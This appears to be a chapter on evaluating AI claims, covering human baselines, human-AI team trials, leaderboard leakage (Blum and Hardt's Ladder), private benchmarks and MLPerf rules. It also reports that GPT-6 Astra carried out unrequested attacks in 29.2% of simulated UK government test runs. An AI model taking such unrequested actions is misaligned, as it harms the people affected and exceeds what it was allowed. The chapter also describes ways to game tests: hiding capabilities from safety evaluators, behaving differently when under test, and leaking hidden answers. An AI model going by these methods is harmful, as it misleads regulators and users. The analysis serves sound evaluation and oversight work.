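With an even number of finishers, ARC Prize takes the slower of the middle two, which gives 40 here. The rule in the second row was official until 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize changed it because one unlucky early choice could ruin a player's score on a level. It also raised the maximum score per level, and says the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point. Leading models scored below 1% at the time, so the same changes could matter much more for a stronger model.

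The forum user momom2 calls the approach "basically p-hacking", a term for trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. Measuring only successful players does raise the human standard. But ARC Prize disclosed the rule, and the rule makes the test harder for AI. ARC Prize also released the step-by-step records for the public games, so critics can calculate other baselines.

On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38% of the official baseline in OpenAI's harness, but about 80% of OpenAI's estimate of the average tester's score. A headline could call either figure a percentage of "human performance".

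GPT-6 Astra's result is less sensitive to this choice. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize summarises this as beating "the median tested human", but the comparison was with the median of those who finished, a stronger group than everyone tested. The result supports a claim about the general public under these conditions, but it doesn't show that Astra would beat experienced puzzle players or people paid to use fewer actions.

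The tools people can use also affect the comparison. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad or way to run code. When Astra played through PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs, ARC Prize treated the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Other benchmarks use very different groups. *VISTA* (2026) describes several of them:

- BabyVision, a visual test, used 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree.
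- AI GameStore recruited 106 people online, and *VISTA* sets the median score of those who played each game to 100.
- For another set of games, *VISTA* uses a single novice as the reference rather than an expert who had studied the rules and practised.

The meaning of "human-level" performance depends on which people the AI is compared with. Readers need to know how the evaluator recruited the group, how much practice and which tools it had, and how people who failed or gave up were counted. ARC Prize, for example, left out a small number of low-effort sessions in which people rushed through the games. Excluding sessions is reasonable if the evaluator sets the rule before looking at the results, but removing weak players afterwards would raise the human baseline.

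### People alone, AI alone and the two together

Comparing people with AI can't show how well they work together. Chan and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same kind of task, and reporting each group's result and the gaps between groups. They also advise evaluators to decide in advance how people and AI may interact, and to state the participants' skill level because the gaps will vary with expertise.

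Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for programming in *CentaurEval*. They recruited 45 students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each participant did two tasks alone and two with GitHub's Copilot, in varying order, with an hour for each task. Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4, also attempted 450 tasks from the same templates without human guidance.

| Condition | Tasks passed | 95% interval |
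|---|---:|---:|
| AI alone | 0.67% | 0.23% to 1.94% |
| AI with help for procedural failures | 2.89% | 1.70% to 4.88% |
| People alone | 18.89% | 12.1% to 28.2% |
| People with AI | 31.11% | 22.5% to 41.3% |

AI raised people's pass rate by 12.2 percentage points, equivalent to 28 passes in 90 attempts instead of 17. The two intervals overlap, but chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, according to a test that compared each person's results with and without AI (p = 0.007).

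People working with AI also used over four times as many tokens per task as the AI alone. But giving the AI more computing, in the form of ten attempts per task, did not make up for the lack of human guidance, and it still passed only 3.11% of these tasks.

Luo and colleagues designed the tasks to need both partners. They accepted a template only if their baseline model passed at most 5% of the trial tasks and every other model they checked passed at most 10%. They also added tedious work to slow down people without AI. The results show that cooperation helped on tasks of this kind, but not how often real programming needs it. The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues expect better ones to solve some of these tasks alone.

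People who use coding agents every day may be unusually good at working with AI, and perhaps out of practice at working without it. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites a writing experiment in which AI feedback brought non-experts close to expert quality, while having AI write the main text made experts' work worse. A developer could therefore find a benefit or a harm depending on whom it recruited and how they used the AI.

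Kulveit and colleagues also cite evidence that a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse if people find the AI harder to predict. They suggest cheap tests of the AI alone for early screening and tests with real people before release. Tests with AI-simulated users can help between those stages, but they probably miss much of the fatigue, bias and variety of real users.

### Help that the score leaves out

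A result can depend on people who are in neither the team nor the comparison group. If a developer's staff spend weeks tuning the setup for their own model and an afternoon tuning it for a rival's, part of the published gap between the two models comes from the staff's work. The developer should therefore report the time spent on each.

Even a little help during a test can make a large difference. In one *CentaurEval* condition, a researcher gave no advice about the solution and stepped in only when Copilot hit certain procedural failures. The pass rate rose from 0.67% to 2.89%, or from 3 to 13 of 450 tasks. If Luo and colleagues had described both conditions as "autonomous", readers could not have known that the higher pass rate depended on a person's help.

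Help is harder to measure in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors had worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and the agents could not see the authors' findings. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, with separate funding for computing.

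The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. These reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. The researchers documented every human intervention and released the reviews and most of the material from the runs, so others can check how independently the agents worked.

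An enzyme discovery announced in September 2026 shows why such records matter. According to Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic credited Claude with helping to find a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

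The two accounts can both be true. Claude may have contributed something new after receiving the group's findings, in which case "helped discover" could be accurate. The group's account is still a serious objection to any claim that Claude made the discovery independently. An outside reviewer would need dated records of what the group knew, what it gave Claude and what Claude proposed afterwards to settle how much each contributed. It would also help to test the model with the same public information but without the group's findings, although the published discovery could now contaminate that test.

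Users can also provide unseen help in ordinary work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that Anthropic's statistics on the longest tasks completed in real Claude sessions partly measure the user, who chose a suitable task, corrected mistakes and may have solved part of it. The statistics can show what people achieve with Claude rather than how long a task Claude can complete alone.

People may also help by deciding which work outsiders see. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and report only the acceptances. In one project they describe, the developers submitted three papers to a workshop and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Readers learn far more from those two numbers than from a claim that an AI-written paper passed peer review. In another project, people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to reviewers,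 so the accepted paper was partly their work.

### Separating the AI's effect from the people's

An evaluator can prevent deliberate reallocation by assigning people to the assisted and unassisted teams at random. But with small teams, chance can still cause a serious imbalance. If the six people in the first example were split randomly into two teams of three, the assisted team would get the scores 80, 100 and 100 one time in ten, producing the false lead of 26.7 points without any manipulation.

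Matching people before assigning them solves this. The evaluator pairs the two people who score 60, the two who score 80 and the two who score 100, then tosses a coin to split each pair between the teams, so both teams start with an average of 80. In a real trial, the evaluator would use scores from earlier work, which measure skill imperfectly, so larger teams would still help.

In a crossover design, each person works both with and without AI, as in *CentaurEval*. The evaluator can then compare each person's results in the two conditions, so moving someone to another team no longer affects the outcome. Half the participants should start with AI and half without it, in case they improve with practice or get tired. They also need different tasks in each condition, because nobody can solve the same problem afresh. The evaluator should balance the tasks so that the easier ones aren't all in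 one condition.

Random assignment and crossover designs cover only the people and tasks that enter the trial, so an evaluator should also report how many people declined to take part, how many tasks participants withheld, and how many they abandoned in each condition. METR's second trial would have looked much more convincing without this information.

Evaluators should describe participants' skill levels specifically enough for readers to compare the participants with themselves. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used freelancers to write marking criteria and judge AI work, and reports that all of them had a top rating on the Upwork marketplace and a job satisfaction score of 100%. This is more informative than calling them "experts". If AI helps beginners more than specialists, evaluators should also give separate results for each group.

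Claims about a whole company should include the total as well as the team averages. In the Will Rogers example, the total stays at 420, so nothing improved. The company should count everyone whose work could have changed, including people who check the AI's output or repair its mistakes, and should report changes in headcount and computing costs. A higher total doesn't prove that AI caused the gain, because the company may also have hired better people or taken on easier projects.

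For any claim that an AI worked alone, the evaluator should keep a log of human interventions from the choice of task to the final result. Each entry should record:

- the time, the person's role and how long they spent
- what they saw before stepping in
- what they told the AI or changed, word for word where possible
- whether they fixed a technical fault, supplied knowledge, suggested an approach or chose among results
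- what the AI did next

The evaluator can score a run as unassisted up to the first human intervention and report the assisted result separately. A buyer who plans to supervise the agent may not mind if someone restarted it after it stalled. But if someone told it which hypothesis to test, the buyer will need a person with the same knowledge to get a similar result.

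## Writing test rules that resist selection

A record of variants, runs or human help is most useful if the evaluator starts it before the first test. A developer that has seen the scores can choose the claim, tasks or model that makes them look best, sometimes without realising it. To guard against this, the evaluator can preregister the test by writing a dated plan before anyone sees a result. Readers can then compare the published results with the plan.

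### Six rules, in order

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Fitting the claim to the best result | An unexpected strength counts only as a preliminary finding | Wording the claim vaguely |
| 2. Freeze the model, settings, tasks and scoring rule | Substitution, dropping tasks, changing the marking | Nobody can quietly fix a poor setup | Running the test secretly before the freeze |
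| 3. Register the number of variants and runs | Hidden best-of-N selection | Paperwork, and less room to experiment | Testing more variants under another name |
| 4. Test on held-out tasks | Contamination and tuning to the questions | Writing and guarding new tasks | Saving the questions when they reach the model |
| 5. Publish every registered result | Hiding poor results | Embarrassment, and clues about unreleased products | Withdrawing before the result becomes official |
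| 6. Retest the winner on fresh tasks | Selection bias | A second set of tasks and a delay | Repeating the retest until the winner does well |

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model repairs software better than a rival's. A testable claim would be "With one attempt per task and at most $2 of computing, Model X at high effort solves more of the evaluator's 400 hidden repair tasks than Model Y." The vaguer claim "Model X is better at coding" would let the developer pick the benchmark after testing.

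The evaluator then records the exact model identifiers, the harness version, the task list and the marking program. The reporting scheme in *Evaluation Cards* includes a check for whether a publicly verifiable, timestamped plan set out the intended claims and the criteria for excluding tasks. The plan should also list the failures that justify a rerun, such as a server crash before the model has answered.

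The evaluator can freeze hidden tasks without revealing them by publishing a cryptographic hash of the task file, which is a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and check that nobody has changed the tasks.

*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system for writing and revising personalised content, followed several of these rules. The researchers fixed the dataset, scoring rules and stopping conditions before the formal test. They also limited how many times they could modify the system and kept every failed attempt. Once they had seen the formal dataset, they could not tune a later version on it and present the new score as independent evidence.

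Registering the number of runs matters most for the tasks that produce the published score. If a developer tries 50 variants on the hidden tasks and reports the best result, luck will raise the published score. Luck on practice tasks won't raise it if the developer tries the variants there and enters only one in the hidden test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested and whether they shared the model and prompt specifications in advance.

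The final retest removes the remaining luck. For example, if eight equally good variants that each solve 70% of tasks on average take a test of 200 hidden tasks, the best score will be about 4.6 points too high on average, by the expected-maximum formula. The evaluator should give the winner 200 fresh tasks and publish the new score as the main result, without averaging it with the first.

Preregistration is still uncommon in AI research. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI conferences and journals don't require it. It also cites a survey in which researchers said preregistration could make projects longer and more stressful, though they recommended it overall.

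### How a leaderboard gives away hidden answers

Even a well-guarded test set loses some of its protection each time the evaluator reports a score on it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack that requires no skill at the task. Its test contest has 12,000 yes-or-no questions, and the public leaderboard uses 4,000 of them without revealing which.

1. The contestant submits many sets of random answers.
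2. The leaderboard returns a score close to 50% for each set.
3. The contestant keeps the sets that scored above 50% by luck.
4. For each question, the contestant submits the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 random sets, the final submission should score about 61% on the leaderboard but still 50% on the other 8,000 questions. Picking the best single set out of the 1,000 would give only about 52.6%, so combining the leaked information raises the leaderboard score far more than ordinary best-of-N selection.

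Rounding the scores is a weak defence, because the attack still works if each reported score is wrong by up to 1.6 points. An AI developer would have no reason to submit random answers, but it exploits the same leak if it repeatedly adjusts a model and keeps the changes that raise its leaderboard score.

### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, gives a contestant a new score only when it beats that contestant's previous best by a set margin. They describe it in terms of error rates, where lower is better. For scores where higher is better, it works like this:

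1. The evaluator chooses a margin and reports the first submission's score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
2. For each later submission, it calculates the score on the hidden tasks.
3. If the score exceeds the last reported score by more than the margin, the evaluator rounds it and reports it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, it repeats the last reported score.

Here is an example with a margin of 2 points:

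| Submission | Real score on hidden tasks | Score to beat | Reported score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70.6 | none | 70 |
| 2 | 71.5 | 72 | 70 |
| 3 | 69.1 | 72 | 70 |
| 4 | 72.7 | 72 | 72 |
| 5 | 73.9 | 74 | 72 |
| 6 | 74.4 | 74 | 74 |

The contestant can't tell that submission 2 did better than submission 1, or that submission 3 did worse, and so can't exploit these small differences. The drawback is that submission 5 gets no credit, even though it may be a real improvement of 1.2 points.

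With k submissions and n hidden examples, the Ladder's error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack makes the error grow with √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can therefore multiply the ordinary leaderboard's error by ten, while the Ladder's limit rises by about a quarter. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) found a randomised version whose error shrinks faster as n grows.

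These formulas leave out constant factors, so they describe how the error grows rather than how large it is. If the constant were 1, the Ladder's error limit for 1,000 submissions and 4,000 examples would be 12 percentage points, too large to settle a close contest.

An evaluator may not know which margin to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates it. The program compares the new submission with the previous best task by task and reports the new score only if the improvement is at least one standard error. Suppose the two give different results on 60 of 500 tasks. If the new submission wins 35 and loses 25, it gains 2 points. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so the program reports the new score. If it wins 33 and loses 27, it gains 1.2 points and the reported score stays the same. Blum and Hardt call this margin a heuristic, because the usual statistical guarantee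 doesn't hold when contestants adapt to earlier scores.

Under the random-answer attack, this version kept the error no larger than luck alone would produce among that many submissions. It therefore stops contestants from combining leaked information, but some ordinary selection bias remains. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on examples for which the leaderboard never reported accuracy, which is why the winner is retested.

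Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The resulting ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and the few changes in the top ten were not statistically significant. Contestants had hardly overfitted in that contest, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an accurate ranking, but it doesn't show whether the Ladder can correct one distorted by overfitting.

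A contestant can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, each with its own previous best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a contestant with ten accounts could force the organiser to use about ten times as many. An AI developer could do something similar by entering model variants through partners or under anonymous labels.

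### Keeping developers uncertain about the tasks

The Ladder protects the answers to a fixed set of questions, but a developer can still learn what kinds of questions a benchmark contains and train only for those.

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models this as a game. The evaluator announces a scoring rule and a method for choosing tasks. The developer then chooses a model, and the evaluator draws the tasks and posts the score. The developer wants the highest score, while the evaluator wants good performance on everything that matters to society but doesn't know all the tasks that involves.

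For example, suppose a model's score in each of three skills is the square root of the share of training effort that the skill receives. The evaluator announces that it will test coding and mathematics but not translation. The developer's best choice is to split its effort between the two tested skills:

| Training effort | Coding | Mathematics | Translation | Published score | Average of all three |
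|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the tested skills | 71% | 71% | 0% | 71% | 47% |
| All three equally | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |

The specialised model gets the higher published score, although it is worse overall. Truong and colleagues prove that if an evaluator is unaware of some relevant tasks, no fixed, published task set can guarantee that the best overall model scores highest. Such a failure is always possible in that situation, but the proof does not show that every fixed benchmark causes a serious one.

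They propose instead to draw a task at random from a private set after the developer has chosen its model. If the developer considers all three skills equally likely to come up, its best choice is to train for all three. This can work even if the evaluator has no translation task, as long as the developer thinks it might have one.

The result therefore depends on what the developer expects to be tested. The further those expectations are from what matters to society, the more overall performance may suffer. A developer that correctly guesses that the evaluator tests only coding and mathematics will neglect translation, just as it did when the task list was public.

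A single random task also gives a very noisy score. Drawing k tasks each round reduces the noise, but the developer sees more tasks over repeated rounds and can better guess the next ones. After t rounds, it has seen kt tasks. If there are F relevant tasks, the theoretical limit on the lost performance is proportional to kt / (kt + F).

The table assumes 400 relevant tasks, a large private pool and scores that vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points.

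| Tasks drawn per round | Standard error of the score | kt / (kt + F) after ten rounds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 points | 2% |
| 4 | 10 points | 9% |
| 32 | 3.5 points | 44% |

An evaluator can counter the leakage by finding what its test misses and adding tasks to cover it. Truong and colleagues suggest using users' reports of failures and regular reviews of which languages and skills the test covers. New questions of the same kind aren't enough, because the developer can keep training for that kind.

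They also offer a rule of thumb for the number of tasks per round. In the example above, where the evaluator corrects 10% of its task mix each round, the rule gives only one or two tasks. The resulting score would have a standard error of 14 to 20 points, making it useless for ranking similar models, so the formula is better for illustrating the trade-off than for choosing the number of tasks. It also treats a certain amount of noise as equal to a certain loss of performance, and an evaluator may value them very differently.

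Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. They used the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of the skills and 90 of the 400 tasks. The developer had a fixed total amount of ability, so improving one skill meant weakening another.

When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected four of the eight skills, however many tasks there were. When the task was random, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best possible overall result. In a second simulation of 200 rounds, the developer's specialisation grew steadily if the evaluator never corrected its test, and grew faster when each round used more tasks. If the evaluator did correct its test, specialisation peaked and then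 declined.

The simulation's results match the theory, but it shares the theory's assumptions. It included no real developers, who can often improve several skills at once with more data or computing power. Correction may also be slower in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, Stanford University's public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

### Private questions and a public design

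Hiding the tasks makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the test is any good. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including the questions, the answers and the rules for marking and combining scores. They would publish its design, which covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

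The SAT is an American university admissions test. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. AI tests need stricter protection, because a model's provider receives the full text of every question and could store it.

An example they cite from 2023 shows why tests need private content. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. The sample is tiny, but a difference that large is unlikely to be luck.

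Their proposal to hide the scoring rules as well is less convincing. Hiding them would stop developers from tuning a model to the way the evaluator combines scores, but the evaluator could then change the rules to favour someone. Publishing a hash of the rules before the test and the rules themselves afterwards would prevent that.

### Official runs at ARC Prize

ARC Prize applies several of these ideas to its puzzles. It counts a score as verified only if it ran the test itself on hidden tasks. Model providers must agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak over time and plans a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

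ARC Prize also compares scores on hidden and public tasks. When an outside team submits a system for verification, ARC Prize accepts the result only if the two scores differ by no more than 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The last limit is generous, because a system that scored 90% on the public games and 76% on the hidden ones would pass, even though the same policy describes the hidden games as easier.

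ARC Prize doesn't let sponsors delay or suppress results. If it tests an unreleased model, it publishes the score within 30 days of the model's public release. But the policy sets no deadline for a model that is never released, so a developer could have several variants tested, release only the best and leave the other scores unpublished. ARC Prize tells providers not to use its tests as a development tool, but doesn't limit the number of variants.

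### Split test sets on Kaggle

Kaggle expects contestants to submit many times, so it divides the hidden answers into two parts. Contestants see their scores on one part throughout the contest, and the other part determines the final ranking. In the contest that Blum and Hardt replayed, the public leaderboard used 3,600 examples and the final ranking used 8,400.

This split protects the final ranking from the random-answer attack, but not from someone who finds the answers elsewhere. In a $10,000 contest about pet adoption, the winning team collected hidden test data from an adoption website. Kaggle later disqualified the team, according to Slashdot's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*. An evaluator who takes held-out tasks from public websites runs the same risk.

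### Separate categories in MLPerf

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Its organiser, MLCommons, separates systems that aren't comparable. According to its *Benchmark Suite Results*, everyone in the Closed division must use the same model as the reference version, so that readers can compare hardware or software directly. The Open division allows a different model or retraining.

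MLPerf also has three availability categories:

- **Available** systems contain only parts that customers can already buy or rent.
- **Preview** systems are not yet available, but the company commits to submitting them as Available later.
- **Research, Development or Internal** covers experimental systems and those a company uses only itself.

Under MLPerf's rules of May 2024, a company that submitted a Preview system had to resubmit it as Available by the next round or the first round after 140 days, whichever was later. If the system didn't perform at least as well as before, allowing for noise, MLPerf marked the Preview result as invalid. insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024) shows that AMD's MI300x chip was listed as available and its EPYC "Turin" processor as a preview in one 2024 round.

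AI leaderboards could use the same categories. Meta could have entered its experimental Maverick as Preview only if it had committed to releasing a model that performed at least as well. Otherwise, the experimental version would have been listed in the research category, separate from models that customers could use.

MLPerf's rules also cover advertising. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to state any difference in division or category when they compare results, and to label scores that MLCommons hasn't reviewed as "unverified". A company that breaks the guidelines has three business days to remove the material, and MLCommons can ban it from future rounds. Without these rules, a company could follow every test procedure and still leave the label off its launch chart.

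The rules do less to ensure that every result is published. Companies see one another's results soon after the submission deadline. In the sample schedule, they can withdraw their own results until nearly three weeks later, shortly before publication. A company that sees it has lost can therefore keep its result out of the public table.

MLPerf's *Inference Rules* also forbid software to detect a benchmark and behave differently for it. The Transaction Processing Performance Council, which sets benchmarks for database systems, has a similar, older rule against "benchmark specials", meaning products or features designed mainly to improve a benchmark result rather than to help ordinary users.

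Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, gives the example of Volkswagen cars that cut their emissions during tests but polluted at up to 40 times the US limit on the road. He advises evaluators to assume that someone is always trying to beat the test. A rule against behaving differently under test helps only if someone also checks for violations.

### Who checks the owner of a private test?

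Outsiders who can't see the tasks have to trust the organisation that owns them, which may depend on the companies it tests. When ARC Prize launched its verification programme, it announced donations from five leading AI developers to support ARC-AGI-3. It says the money doesn't affect testing or scores.

ARC Prize discloses its donors, gives them no access to hidden tasks and excludes staff and board members from decisions about companies in which they have an interest. But excluding individuals doesn't remove the organisation's own interest in keeping its donors. The launch announcement also said that independent academics would "audit and validate" the testing method. Under the current policy, they review the general approach but not each result.

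Scale AI has a different conflict of interest, because it sells training data to AI developers and also runs SEAL, a set of private leaderboards. Truong and colleagues warn that this training data may resemble SEAL's test tasks, which would give Scale's customers an advantage even if no test question leaked. Neither case is evidence that the owner has favoured anyone, but a buyer should still ask who pays the owner and whether an unpaid outsider has rerun any of the tests.

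MLPerf lets competitors check each other. Its review committee works by "balance of interests rather than by avoiding conflict of interest". Every company that submits results must review at least one other submission and can inspect all the code. Rivals have the expertise and motive to find violations, so this is a strong check on individual results, but a weaker one on the rules themselves, because the companies can vote together to depart from them and customers have no vote.

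The owner of a private test can make it easier to trust by publishing hashes of the tasks beforehand, releasing old tasks after replacing them, and letting a second organisation run part of the test. Gal adds that the person who designs a safety measure shouldn't also try to break it, since the two jobs call for opposite incentives. Likewise, the person who tunes a model for the highest score on a capability test shouldn't also decide which passes count.

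### When one setup doesn't suit every model

Freezing the setup prevents a developer from choosing a flattering one, but it can lock in a setup that suits one model badly. Reporting separate results solves this better than making an exception for one developer. The evaluator can run every model with a common setup, as in MLPerf's Closed division, and then let each developer supply its own setup for a “second” result. ARC Prize applies the same principle with its two harnesses.

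The developer should submit its own setup before the hidden test begins. If it can try ten setups on the hidden tasks and keep the best, the resulting score has the selection problem that preregistration was supposed to prevent. All developers should also get the same practice tasks and tuning time.

Evaluators will still make honest mistakes. If a frozen harness turns out to cut off one model's answers, for example, the evaluator should repair it, rerun every model and publish both sets of scores with an explanation.

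### Disclosure and unreleased products

A developer may have a good reason not to reveal that it is testing a new model. Rivals could learn from a list of registered variants what the developer plans to release and how well the work is going.

The developer can instead give a sealed plan to the evaluator and publish only the plan's hash and date. MLPerf already has a similar rule for preview systems, which can depend on private software if the company identifies it with a checksum, a fingerprint of the program file. The company is expected to make the software available by a later round.

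The evaluator can withhold scores until the product launches and publish the scores of abandoned variants under neutral names, such as "variant 4". It also needs to set a final deadline for publication, because otherwise a developer could keep a bad result hidden by never launching the model. Rivals might still learn something from the anonymous scores, especially if there are only two or three of them.

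The number of variants reveals much less and can be published on launch day, so readers can estimate how much luck may have helped the winner.

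## Safety tests, where a low score suits the developer

Test rules usually have to stop a developer from reporting its luckiest or strongest result, but in safety testing the developer may prefer the weakest one. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for developers of the most advanced models to set risk tiers in advance and describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. A high score on a test of dangerous skills, such as hacking, can therefore add costs or delay a launch. A developer can avoid both if its model scores lower than it could have, which evaluators call under-elicitation whether or not anyone intended it.

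### Ways to make a capable model look weak

A developer can lower a score through the same choices that can raise it. It can test an early variant weaker than the one it plans to sell, or test several variants and report the lowest score. If ten equally capable variants each have a standard error of 3 points, the lowest score will be about 4.6 points too low on average.

Refusals can have a much larger effect. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a refused task normally counts as a failure. Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 tasks but refuses 50 of those 60. It scores 10%, which fairly measures what an ordinary user would get from it. But someone who words the requests cleverly, or steals the weights and trains the refusals away, could get it to solve all 60.

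A weak harness also lowers the score. OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, so leaving useful settings off can hide much of a model's skill.

Allowing few attempts hides skills that a model shows only occasionally. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a harmful task, ten independent attempts will all fail 60% of the time. Someone with 50 attempts and a way to recognise success would succeed 92% of the time. When n attempts have all failed, an evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above:

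1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column below shows what a person with 50 attempts could achieve if the true rate were at that limit.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of a success in 50 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |

A report that a model "never succeeded" therefore means little without the number of attempts.

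A developer can also assign its best engineers to the product and leave the safety tests to people with less experience or time. The safety report could list every setting accurately and still give a low score, because nobody skilled had tried to improve the setup. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time, which could reveal such an imbalance. They suggest sharing sensitive measures like this only with a select group, such as outside auditors.

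The incentive changes again when the test measures safeguards, because the developer then wants a high score. It can get one by testing stronger safeguards than it deploys. Suppose a filter lets through 10 of 1,000 harmful requests in the test, but the developer uses a looser filter in the product because the strict one annoys legitimate customers. If the looser filter lets through 50, the product allows five times as many harmful requests as the report suggests.

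These are possible ways to game a safety test, not accusations. Under-elicitation can easily happen by accident, so a low score from a poor setup is not by itself evidence of intent. The weak setups documented on public benchmarks came mostly from people with no reason to want a low score, such as academics who tested old models on default settings.

### Comparing the launch with the safety report

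An outsider can check for under-elicitation by putting the settings in a model's launch announcement beside those in its safety report. Here is an invented example:

| Setting | Launch announcement | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Final model | Variant from two months earlier |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | Medium |
| Harness | The company's own coding agent | Basic command line |
| Attempts per task | Eight, with a checker choosing | One |
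| Refusals | Almost never triggered | Left on |
| Result | 82% on software repair | 31% on hacking tasks |

Both scores may be accurate, since they come from different setups. The company can use the 82% to tell customers that its model works like an expert engineer, and the 31% to tell regulators that the model lacks the skill for serious attacks.

Measuring the under-elicitation requires running the hacking tasks with the launch setup, because the 51-point gap also reflects the difference in tasks. If that raised the score from 31% to 55% and the developer's threshold were 50%, the choice of setup would have determined whether the model needed extra safeguards.

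Some differences between the safety and launch setups have innocent explanations. Safety tests often have to begin before training has finished, and an isolated test machine may not support every feature of the product. A safety test that uses a stronger setup than the launch did is no cause for concern. Rows where the safety setup is weaker deserve attention, because a criminal who buys the product gets the same effort settings and tools as any other customer.

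Safety reports don't always give enough detail to fill in the table. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers disclosed about elicitation with what the EU Code requires. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it records flexible token limits in the cyber tests and pass@5 results in some of the weapons tests. These disclosures are useful because five attempts and a flexible token limit make a model less likely to look weak by chance.

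GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, allows a partial comparison between capability and safety tests. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the result widely quoted at launch, with high reasoning effort and OpenAI's own context features. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These classifiers screen a model's requests and answers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so in this respect the institute tested a less restricted system than customers get.

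The classifiers therefore don't distort the comparison. The institute also published the unflattering result that, in full simulation, Astra carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test measured how the model behaves rather than the most it can do. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it did not use weak tests to keep the model below that threshold.

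The facts above are only partly reassuring. A pre-release version can differ from the final model, and they don't show whether OpenAI's own safety tests used the same effort, harness and number of attempts as at launch. Those settings matter most for any other risk on which OpenAI reported a low score.

### METR's method for judging elicitation

An evaluator with access to the model can do more than compare documents. In March 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after moderate further work on its setup, partly to make it harder for a developer to adjust a model so that it fails the test tasks but keeps the underlying skill. The method has five main steps.

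1. The evaluators give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, and a good harness. If there are several variants or harnesses, they use the one that performs best.
2. They run a set of development tasks, study the failures and improve the setup. They stop when they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing.
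3. They run the improved setup on separate test tasks.
4. They read the failed runs and correct failures that had nothing to do with the model's skill.
5. They add a safety margin for improvements that other people may find later.

METR calls a failure spurious if a small change would fix it on almost any task. Examples include refusals, crashes, badly formatted prompts and answers submitted early with plenty of budget left. A real failure, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix for one kind of task could harm performance on another. For instance, checking every step reduces mistakes but may use up the agent's tokens. Evaluators can either correct these failures during the test, or try to fix them on the development tasks and accept any that remain.

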